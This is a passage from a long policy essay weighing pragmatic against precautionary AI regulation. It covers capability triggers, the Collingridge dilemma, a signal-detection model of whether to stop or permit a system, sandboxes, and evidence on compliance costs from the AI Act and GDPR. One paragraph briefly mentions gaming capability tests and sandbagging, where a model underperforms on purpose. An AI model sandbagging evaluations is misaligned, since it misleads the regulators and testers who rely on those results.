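4. People can correct the mistakes that happen in the meantime.

If all four are true, governments should enforce existing law and fill gaps as they appear.

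Hospitals provide some of the best evidence for the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in practice missed two thirds of cases. Such a tool is dangerous if a ward relies on it, but not if it remains a research project. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise prefers case-based rules for specific applications to one overarching law.

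Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for regulating AI as a technology as well as through its applications. One reason is that some harm comes from the way separate uses interact. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points to feedback loops and cascading failures among AI systems and the institutions that depend on them, and argues that these can justify precaution even on a cost-benefit test. Suppose a hundred banks use the same model, it misreads a market signal, and they all sell at once. This could happen even though each bank's use of the model may have looked reasonable to its supervisor.

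For the second premise, the libertarian Cato Institute points out that discrimination and fraud already have legal frameworks, particularly in heavily regulated industries. But a systematic review of academic literature described in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution* found fifty existing or future gaps that AI causes in US law. Fifty sounds like a lot. It doesn't refute the claim that existing law covers *most* uses, since nobody has counted the uses, and some of the gaps have yet to open. A pragmatist might even welcome the list as a work plan. It does mean that "existing law first" can't be an excuse for stopping there. (Whether regulators have the staff and powers to enforce that law is a separate problem.)

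The EU's AI Act is the best evidence for the third premise. Its drafters originally wrote it for systems with a specific purpose, then added a section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that they never adapted the definition of a "serious incident", so the section on models relies on a definition meant for systems. According to Leicht, the later shift towards using more computing power when models run made the Act's training threshold and pre-release duties onerous and confusing, and the EU had to adjust again through a code of practice. An article in the legal publication Lawfare adds that many more models than legislators intended have crossed such thresholds or soon will.

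Old rules also linger. The Technology Liberation Front essay cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. This is weak evidence that the rules are outdated, because a rule that works doesn't need updating. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) adds that laws made for one technology protect incumbents and become brittle. But it recommends legal change that is "rare, modest, and general", which is hard to reconcile with pragmatism because a rule that fills one demonstrated gap is usually specific.

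Legislators can also plan for mistakes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) notes that the AI Act has annexes that the EU can update and allows for delegated acts, which let the European Commission change details without a new statute. Another option is to legislate in broad principles, which tend to stay relevant longer than specific numbers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) compares the two approaches for frontier AI and notes that detailed rules give companies little incentive to find better ways of complying. Early AI rules do seem to miss their target fairly often, but the claim that they are hard to change is weaker, since the EU has already amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus.

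The fourth premise comes from the way engineers learn. The Technology Liberation Front essay argues that most failures of algorithms are mundane and hard to foresee, so only experience will reveal them. It quotes the writer Virginia Postrel's description of mistakes as "correctable by-products of experimentation". This is often right, because a company can patch a chatbot overnight but could not repair a bridge that quickly.

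However, somebody has to notice the mistake, and fixing it has to stop the damage. According to the OECD report, the European Environment Agency has raised another difficulty: by the time researchers have clear evidence that a fast-changing technology does harm, its makers have modified it and can claim that the new version is safe. This is a problem for AI because a developer may well replace a model before anyone publishes a careful study of it.

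### Three test cases

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to take an antacid and go to bed, and he dies of a heart attack. The harm comes from one use, and his family can sue. If the company advertised the chatbot's medical knowledge, consumer protection law also applies. R Street Institute's *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* expects that body of law, along with agencies' powers to recall products, to be an important backstop when developers break their promises. The developer can change how the chatbot responds to chest pain within days. Medical device rules may not cover a general chatbot that nobody sold as a medical product, but a legislature could close that gap without writing a general AI law. All four premises hold up reasonably well in this case, although the fixes come only after patients have been harmed.

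A hiring tool that marks down older applicants is a harder case for pragmatism. Employers may not discriminate by age, whether or not they use software to do it. AEI's *The best AI law may be one that already exists* objected to a Texas bill that would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, because companies were already subject to anti-discrimination laws. But an applicant who sees only a rejection email may not notice the bias, and nobody will correct it if it goes unnoticed. Because pragmatism requires a demonstrated gap in existing law before adding a rule, harm that stays hidden can't justify a new rule either. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that governments that demand too much evidence will systematically neglect some risks, and cites the old debates over tobacco.

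The solution is a rule that produces evidence. For example, it could require employers to test the hiring tool on applicants of different ages and keep the results. This would give rejected applicants a chance to use discrimination law, so it wouldn't duplicate that law.

Suppose a developer sells a model as a coding assistant, and nearly all its customers use it as one, but it can also find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. Attacking a power station is already a crime, so the second premise holds, at least formally. The first is doubtful, because the danger comes from a general skill, and people who misuse it won't seek a regulator's approval. The fourth clearly fails, because nobody can reverse the deaths from a long blackout, and a developer that has published the model's weights can't withdraw the skill. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate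 AI before deployment* concludes that states should intervene before anyone develops potentially dangerous systems.

A pragmatist can respond with a capability trigger, a duty that legislators enact now but that applies only once a model reaches a measured level of ability. A statute might require frontier developers to test each new model on simulated power station controls. If the model fails nearly every test, it goes on sale as usual. If it breaks into more than, say, a fifth of the systems, the developer must limit access to vetted customers and protect the weights against theft. This is still pragmatism of a kind, since the test demonstrates the gap before anyone gets hurt. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends linking reporting duties and reviews to thresholds of risk and capability.

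Leicht thinks conditional rules are elegant in theory but do very badly in practice. Companies can't tell whether the duty will apply to them if the trigger is vague, such as an expert panel's verdict, and they can game a precise trigger by training the model for the test or making it underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. Gaming is the most serious of these problems. Independent testers who keep their tests secret could reduce it, but probably not eliminate it. Still, a capability test is meant to measure what legislators are worried about, which a count of training operations is not.

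Capability triggers also make the pragmatist position less consistent. Nobody knows whether a model has crossed the threshold until someone tests it, so the duty to test has to cover models that have harmed no one and may never do so. Pragmatists who accept this duty accept an ex ante rule without a demonstrated harm, which concedes part of the precautionary case, although only for a handful of developers.

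### Resilience and institutional reform

Another answer to the third case is to protect the power station. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. In November 2026 they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation based on four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs a broad set of defences, and making the models behave well is only one part of it. They consider resilience, roughly the ability to absorb a shock and recover, the most neglected defence and argue that it should become central.

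The "missing quadrant" is the corner of a chart for people who take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people hold this view. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to remove them. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that outlook, so they concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

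In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, an enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic that trials are the bottleneck, but also want to ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps with more testing by computer simulation.

This differs from the pragmatism that ICLE recommends. Anyone who relies on existing law assumes that the institutions applying it work reasonably well, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they do. They also base a programme on the fourth premise, arguing that mistakes will be correctable if hospitals, banks and utilities prepare for them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case restricting one developer's model will at best delay attackers until they get hold of another.

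The claim of neglect has some support. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from December, that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

But if organisations change slowly, they will also be slow to build defences. A utility may need years to replace vulnerable equipment, while a criminal gang can adopt a new model in an afternoon. Kapoor and colleagues do have a reason to think there is time. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. This evidence is relevant to how soon AI will automate AI research, but it is much less reassuring about hacking,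 where success is very easy to verify.

### The timing dilemma

In 1980 the scholar David Collingridge described a problem that often comes up in arguments about AI rules. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but know little about its effects. By the time governments understand them, businesses and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. According to Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma*, Collingridge thought governments could manage the dilemma but not solve it.

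The OECD report gives the example of a regulator in the early days of steam power who has to approve the first engine and has access to modern science. Worried about global warming, the regulator might well refuse, which would prevent most of the prosperity that followed industrialisation. Without modern science, the regulator could not have foreseen either the warming or the prosperity. The report suggests that the regulator could instead have run small pilots or allowed the engine subject to periodic reviews.

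Pragmatists cite the first half of the dilemma. Leicht compares AI legislators to the British commanders at Singapore in the Second World War, who prepared heavy guns for an attack from the sea and lost the city to an army that came overland from the north. People who want early action cite the second half. Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, had argued in late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, and later complained that the country had lost a lot of valuable time. Both sides also worry about powerful companies. Dickinson thinks that early laws entrench incumbents, while Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, fears that by the time late laws arrive, a new set of billionaires will be ready to capture the regulators.

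Leicht also accepts much of the second half. A fairly small improvement could push a model over the threshold where it becomes dangerous, so a government that waits for visible effects on jobs, growth or safety may learn of the danger too late.

The dilemma alone can't settle the dispute, because the answer also depends on how fast knowledge grows and how fast control declines. Regulators learn something from every month that the medical chatbot is in use, and the developer can still change the product next year. Once a model's weights are published, such lessons can only help with later models.

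In their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments use the early period to prepare. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now while acquiring powers to gather information, protecting whistleblowers, learning how to test frontier models, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock argue that this capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

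Much of this should appeal to both camps, but the essay assumes that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks, which some supporters of precaution would dispute. It also claims "only negligible burdens" on companies, which is believable for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory government testing. Even after building this capacity, a government still has to decide when to use it.

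## Stop, permit or wait: a model of the choice

A regulator deciding on a new AI system can err by stopping a safe system or by permitting a harmful one. Kaivanto puts both errors into a formula using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that engineers first used to tell radar echoes from noise. The formula covers only the weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles, and it produces one or the other depending on the inputs.

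### Two mistakes and one threshold

Call the cost of wrongly stopping a safe system C₁. It consists mostly of benefits that people never get. Call the cost of wrongly permitting a harmful system C₂, meaning how much worse off society is than if the regulator had stopped it. If the system is harmful with probability *p*, the ratio of the two expected costs is

R = (1 − *p*)C₁ / (*p*C₂)

The regulator then tests the system and gets a noisy score, with higher scores suggesting harm. Safe systems score 0 on average and harmful ones score *d*, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. So *d* measures how well the evidence separates the two groups. If we test one safe and one harmful system, the harmful one gets the higher score 50% of the time when *d* is 0, 76% when *d* is 1, and 92% when *d* is 2.

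The regulator should stop a system if its score is more than R times as likely to come from a harmful system as from a safe one. For these bell curves, a score of *x* is exp(*dx* − *d*²/2) times as likely to come from a harmful system. Setting that equal to R and solving for *x* gives the rule:

Stop if the score exceeds *d*/2 + ln(R)/*d*

The threshold falls as harm becomes more likely or more severe. But scientists usually fix their threshold in advance, at a 5% chance of a false alarm, whatever the consequences of a mistake. Kaivanto thinks the precautionary principle exists largely to correct this habit. A regulator may still have good reason to act when a study finds "no significant evidence of harm".

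### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrongly stopping a safe system costs $20 million and wrongly permitting a harmful one costs $1 billion. One regulator, Anna, thinks 5% of such systems are harmful. Another, Ben, thinks 0.5% are. The last column gives the average cost per system of each regulator's mistakes if that regulator's estimate of *p* is right.

| | *d* | R | Threshold | Safe systems stopped | Harmful systems stopped | Cost of mistakes |
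|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (*p* = 5%) | 1 | 0.38 | −0.47 | 68% | 93% | $16.5m |
| Anna (*p* = 5%) | 2 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 30% | 93% | $9.2m |
| Ben (*p* = 0.5%) | 1 | 3.98 | 1.88 | 3% | 19% | $4.7m |
| Ben (*p* = 0.5%) | 2 | 3.98 | 1.69 | 5% | 62% | $2.8m |

Out of 1,000 systems, Anna expects 50 to be harmful. With *d* = 1, she stops 46 of them, along with 646 of the 950 safe ones. Ben expects five to be harmful and stops one of them, along with 30 safe ones. They use the same rule and the same costs and disagree only about *p*, though an observer might conclude that Anna believes in precaution and Ben in innovation. A disagreement about C₂ would look much the same. If Ben came to think that a harmful system does $10 billion of damage, he would behave almost exactly like Anna, even with his estimate of *p* unchanged.

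The inputs also determine who has to prove what, even though neither Anna nor Ben has adopted a rule about the burden of proof. An average safe system scores 0, which is above Anna's threshold, so a developer needs unusually good test results before she permits a system. An average harmful system scores 1, which is below Ben's threshold, so he needs unusually bad results before he acts.

Better evidence helps Anna and Ben in different ways. When *d* rises from 1 to 2, Anna stops fewer than half as many safe systems and catches the same share of harmful ones. Ben catches three times as many harmful systems but also stops a few more safe ones. Both reduce the loss from their mistakes by roughly 40%, so even if they disagree on most other things, they should be able to agree on funding better tests.

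Much of the argument about principles is therefore an argument about *p*, C₁ and C₂. That makes it more tractable, because people can look for evidence about a probability. But forecasters differ widely on extreme AI risks, and C₁ and C₂ depend partly on value judgments, such as how much weight to give future generations. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over every input.

The costs also depend on what the regulator does. A two-month delay, a restriction to vetted customers and a ban each need a separate calculation. Kaivanto gives the example of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Harms like these count as costs of the intervention. This answers Sunstein's complaint that precautionary regulators look at only some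 of the risks, provided that somebody counts them honestly.

### Three zones

If R is low enough, almost any test result will exceed the threshold, so the regulator should stop the system without waiting for more tests. If R is high enough, almost no result will, so the regulator should permit the system. For values of R in between, the decision depends on the evidence, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

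The width of the middle zone depends on *d* and on how small a chance of a contrary test result the regulator is willing to ignore. With *d* = 1 and the tolerance used in Kaivanto's diagrams, the zone runs from an R of about 0.04 to about 23. With the example's costs, a regulator should stop a system outright only if the chance of harm is above 32%, and permit it outright only if the chance is below about one in 1,200. Anna and Ben are both well inside the middle zone. So a credible threat of serious damage is not enough to justify stopping a system before looking at the evidence.

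The word "wait" is a little misleading, however. The basic model has only one date, and the formula turns every score into a decision to stop or permit. The model doesn't determine whether the product should stay on sale during monitoring, which is what the company and any victims would most like to know.

The middle zone shrinks as the evidence gets worse. At *d* = 0.2 it runs only from about 0.57 to 1.75, so Anna would stop everything and Ben would permit everything. For people who distrust the scientists, *d* is 0 however good the tests are, and the zone disappears. They want the system stopped if their R is below 1 and on the market if it is above 1, so a small difference in R can lead to opposite demands. Kaivanto suggests that this can polarise a society even if everyone is willing to make trade-offs. If so, publishing more test results won't help much unless both sides trust the testers.

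Some people reject certain trade-offs altogether, holding for example that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. Kaivanto calls such commitments protected values. In the formula they make C₂ infinite and R zero, so no test result makes any difference. Someone who treats the freedom to innovate in the same way makes C₁ infinite and would permit everything. If both costs are infinite, R is undefined and the formula can't be used. Kaivanto therefore leaves the strongest forms of both principles out of the model. This is the part of the dispute that is about principle, so better estimates won't settle it.

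### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Waiting makes sense if the better evidence would save more than the delay costs. Suppose another six months would raise *d* from 1 to 2. According to the table, that would save Anna about $7 million per system and Ben about $2 million. If the delay costs $4 million per system, Anna should wait and Ben should decide now.

But waiting doesn't always improve the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some side effects take years to show, whoever is using the product. Others appear only when many people use it, so a regulator who keeps it off the market learns little about them. Waiting delays the product's benefits, but releasing it to learn more is risky if the release can't be undone.

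Economists' advice depends on how they assume society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) assumes that society learns about the dangers over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Joshua Gans assumes that people learn from using the technology. He found that this can justify spreading it faster, as long as adoption is reversible, according to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

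Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both and recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how fast a developer may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might allow 100,000 users in the first quarter and a million in the second, then raise or freeze the cap depending on what has gone wrong. They prove that, in their model, no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the developer privately learns. The developer is more willing to take risks than society, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. If it still chooses to stay below the cap, it must see some value in holding back, and society, which has more to lose, benefits too. So the regulator doesn't need to know everything the developer knows. They leave the hard questions to democratic debate: where to set the limit, who should set it and how to enforce it.

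Koh and Sanguanmoo also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight. In their view, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, and scaling them up had taught us a great deal. Their point about learning is a good one, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence, because someone who takes a 5% risk of disaster will usually come to no harm, whether or not the risk was worth taking.

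Waiting is also of little use to a government that can't act later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies when to pause AI development, but any such plan assumes that somebody can order a pause. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, sets out three general conditions that delay must meet to create a real option: a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision still to make. Britain would struggle to meet the first, since MPs complained in 2026 that the country had no power to stop a model.

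### Sandboxes

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* adds that a company can learn how the technology would work in its own organisation by running a small pilot at limited cost, but not by merely waiting. Regulators can apply the same idea through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product under limits of time and scale, sometimes with relaxed rules.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the term "sandbox" in 2016 with a scheme for financial start-ups. According to Kaivanto, 142 sandboxes were open around the world by 2024, in fields from insurance to energy. Financial sandboxes usually run for six months. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in May 2024, and the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox.

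Guerreiro and colleagues use a two-stage model to show why this can work. The regulator first chooses between full release and a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it. The right trial size depends on how much the regulator would learn from adding another user and how much harm that user's access might cause. The method works even if developers are too optimistic and nobody can tell by how much. A tax on expected harm would have to account for each developer's beliefs, and developers would have a reason to lie about them.

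When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people doubted that a company would restrict its own product in order to learn about the risks. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

A sandbox changes R only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefits, perhaps because a supervisor can end the trial early, or if the trial produces valuable information. Kaivanto's argument that a sandbox keeps R in the middle zone by limiting the scale of the trial is therefore only partly right. Suppose a harmful system would do $100 billion of damage, with Anna's 5% and *d* = 1 as before. R is then 0.0038, so she should stop the system whatever the tests show. A trial with 1% of the users might cut the damage to $1 billion, but it would also cut the direct benefits from $20 million to $200,000, so R would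 not change. If refusing the trial also meant losing information worth $5 million, R would rise to about 0.1, and the trial would be worth considering.

This logic works well for a hiring tool. A trial with 1% of employers exposes about 1% of applicants, and the regulator can end it. It works much less well for a frontier model, for several reasons:

- **Harm may not depend on the number of users.** Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it does. But a single tester who uses a model to attack a power grid could do more damage than a million people who use it to write emails. If the model can act on the internet, it can reach systems whose owners never agreed to take part.
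- **The regulator may be unable to end the trial.** Guerreiro and colleagues find that when a release is irreversible, as it is once someone has copied the model's weights, the two-stage policy collapses into a choice between permitting and forbidding. A trial on the developer's own servers avoids this as long as nobody steals the weights.
- **The testers may be the wrong people.** Kaivanto distinguishes naive, well-behaved and malicious users. Criminals don't apply to join sandboxes, so six months with carefully chosen banks may reveal very little about misuse.

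Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes suit particular applications of a general-purpose model but not the model itself, because nobody can list all its uses and what harm they might do. This is sensible, but it also counts against the formula, because if nobody can estimate C₂ for a trial of a frontier model, nobody can estimate it for a full release either. The most a regulator can do is apply the formula to one danger at a time, such as attacks on the power grid, and check whether the answer changes across a reasonable range of estimates.

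### When delay multiplies the damage

Cascading failures are a reason to act before the estimates are good. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that they often make the downsides of delay "multiplicative", while those of early action are often "linear and additive". The paper compares this to a pandemic, where closing borders helps most at the start, when officials know least about the disease. The case for drastic action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves.

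To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a widely used model may have a fault. If the fault exists, it has already done $1 million of damage, and the total doubles every month. Restrictions that would prevent any further damage cost $5 million a month. If the fault certainly exists, waiting becomes more expensive than acting after five months. If there is only a 5% chance that it exists, the expected cost of waiting exceeds the cost of acting after ten months. A probability twenty times lower adds only five months, so getting *p* exactly right matters less when harm doubles than it did for Anna and Ben.

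But harm doesn't keep doubling forever. An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect, and a software fault as it runs out of vulnerable machines. If the damage can't exceed $500 million, the expected loss from a 5% chance of it is at most $25 million, and restrictions lasting longer than five months would cost more than that.

The costs of early action can also compound. A rule that reduced annual economic growth from 2% to 1.9% would leave the economy about 3% smaller after thirty years than it otherwise would have been. The paper's own example of early action, requiring extra guardrails when interim tests look bad, is fairly cheap, but a ban on a general-purpose technology would not be.

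So the argument is strong for a model that runs trading systems or power stations, where one failure can cause the next, and weak for a system that works in isolation. The paper makes the same distinction and leaves testing it in specific settings to future research.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* draws on a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be more useful than an early one. This could happen if, for example, safety researchers learn more from a month with a powerful model than from a month with a weak one. A government that can persuade developers to accept only one pause might do better to use it later.

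## Does ethical oversight reduce innovation?

Most AI rules allow a product but require more work from the company, which has to check its data, write documentation, tell customers what the system does and keep a person involved in the system's decisions. The product may arrive later or cost more, or an investor may fund something simpler. Economists have measured effects like these, but mostly for laws that were not written for AI.

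### Ethics and safety

Ethics-focused oversight imposes duties about rights, fairness, transparency and human review. Safety oversight addresses catastrophic harm through duties such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and protecting its weights from theft. People tend to call both "AI regulation" and argue about its drawbacks as if it were one thing.

A rule might require a company that sells a CV-screening tool built on a frontier model to test the tool for bias, tell applicants that software ranked them, and let a person overturn a rejection. That would help a woman whom the tool marked down for her age, but it would do nothing about the underlying model's ability to hack into a power station's systems. Requiring the developer to test the model for hacking skills would help protect the power station, but it would not help the applicant.

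Ethics-focused rules and safety rules also affect different companies. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness, according to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). They apply to anyone who sells a hiring tool in the EU, including a firm with six employees. Safety duties fall mostly on a handful of frontier developers, for whom the main burden is probably delay. The best-known studies of regulation and innovation concern privacy and labour law, so they can roughly indicate the cost of ethics-focused AI rules but are a poor guide to the cost of safety testing.

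### The trade-off argument

The case against ethical oversight has four premises:

1. Oversight makes products more expensive to develop and sell.
2. The cost falls hardest on small firms.
3. As a result, there is less innovation.
4. The loss is greater than the harm that oversight prevents.

Researchers usually measure innovation by investment in young companies or by the number of new firms, products or patents. Governments also count how many businesses use the technology. A country could do well on one measure and poorly on another, for example by adopting AI quickly but buying all of it from abroad. In a 2025 staff paper, the European Commission reported that 13.5% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI, compared with a target of 75% by 2030. Among large companies, the share was 41%. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun to apply, so the cost of complying with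 them is unlikely to be the main reason for the low overall figure.

### What compliance costs

The main official estimate is in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which assumes that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. The first three rows of the table come from that assessment. The last row comes from CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a note by the think tank that led the underlying cost study.

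| Item | Who pays | Estimated cost | In the Commission's compliance total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks, documentation, information for users | Developer | €6,000–7,000 per system | Yes |
| Review of documents by an outside body, where the law requires one | Developer | €3,000–7,500 per system | No, listed separately |
| Human oversight | Deployer | €5,000–8,000 a year | No |
| New quality management system | Developer | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | No |

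The first item is about 4% of the development cost. Its components add up to nearly €11,000, but the Commission deducted about a third for work that a competent company would do anyway. It then assumed that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk and estimated a total of €100 million to €500 million a year for the EU, plus about €100 million for verification.

A quality management system is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff called including the cost of such a system "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. That is plausible for a maker of heart monitors, which has to satisfy medical device law anyway, but much less so for two engineers selling their first CV-screening tool, who could spend more on the quality system than on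 the product.

Some critics, by contrast, have overstated the Act's cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, applied a 17% overhead from the CEPS study to all AI spending in Europe and concluded that the Act would cost more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, about a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Limiting the overhead to high-risk systems would alone cut the estimate by about nine tenths.

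However, nobody knew how many systems would count as high-risk. The German MEP Axel Voss disputed the 10% assumption because the Act defined the category so broadly, and he asked the European Parliament for a substitute assessment (*Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, 2022). The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own quality-control body, had also given a negative opinion on a draft of the impact assessment (*Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*).

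The European Commission's newer figures are also shaky. In 2025 it estimated that costs would be 34% higher if the high-risk duties began before technical standards were ready, based on a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary AI pledge. A fifth of them expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The average is 34% if we use the midpoint of each range, 80% for the top group, and zero for the companies that gave no figure. Without those companies, it is about 57%. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission's estimates of savings from simplification as "overly simplistic and one-sided".

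Oversight adds cost, but for one product the burden ranges from about 4% of the development budget to well over 100%, depending mostly on whether the company already has a quality system.

### Small firms and thresholds

The average small or medium-sized firm in the EU produces €174,000 of value added a year, and the average firm with fewer than ten employees produces €69,000, according to the 2021 impact assessment. A €7,000 compliance cost is therefore 4% of a year's value added for the average small or medium-sized firm, 10% for the average firm with fewer than ten employees, and about 0.01% for the average large company.

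The Commission argued at the time that small firms would also gain more from the Act, because customers need more reassurance about a company they have never heard of and one European rulebook is easier to handle than 27 national ones. By 2025 it accepted that smaller companies bore a disproportionate share of the burden and proposed extending some of their concessions to somewhat larger firms.

Exempting small firms spares them the cost of compliance, but they face that cost suddenly when they outgrow the exemption. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied such a threshold in French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees.

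That could simply mean that firms of this size are different, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Firms normally innovate more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, as if they didn't want to grow past it. Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

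Incremental patents declined but radical ones did not, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants to cross it by a wide margin. Aghion and colleagues also model the labour rules purely as a tax, so the welfare loss they report does not account for any benefit to workers.

For AI, the lesson is mainly about where to set the threshold and how sharply obligations should rise there. A hiring-software firm with 49 employees might well put off hiring the fiftieth if that triggered a requirement for a €300,000 quality system. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a frontier developer is unlikely to turn away customers at that level to avoid publishing a safety framework.

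### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the closest large-scale precedent for ethics-focused AI rules. It protects individual rights, applies across industries and covers small firms. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data. They must let people see and delete their data, and can be fined up to 4% of global revenue.

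*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to the United States, according to the journal publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021). The gap was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

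The fall in European deals is relative to American ones, so a 5% rise in Europe and a 40% rise in America would also have appeared as a fall of 25%. But a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is probably not the explanation. The effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, which suggests that part of it was a temporary reaction to uncertainty.

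In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by about 21%. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, but this was not statistically significant, so the data could not rule out zero effect. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. In a later version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) added a comparison between industries that depend on data and those that don't. Financing rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the data-dependent European industries. This is good evidence that the law had an effect, since a general loss of interest in Europe should have affected both kinds of industry.

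The evidence on products is weaker. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and new releases fell by 47.2%. Although most apps fail, developers can't tell in advance which will succeed, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the value they got from apps.

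Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was clearing out its store at the same time. Google announced a minimum technical standard in December 2017 and then removed apps that nobody had updated. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no comparable drop, although the same law applied there. Downloads from Google's store rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018.

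The comparison with Apple casts doubt on the estimates of a third and a half but does not disprove them. Apple charges developers $99 a year, so most abandoned apps had presumably gone already, leaving fewer marginal ones for the law to push out. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law clearly removed some products, but the estimates are probably too high.

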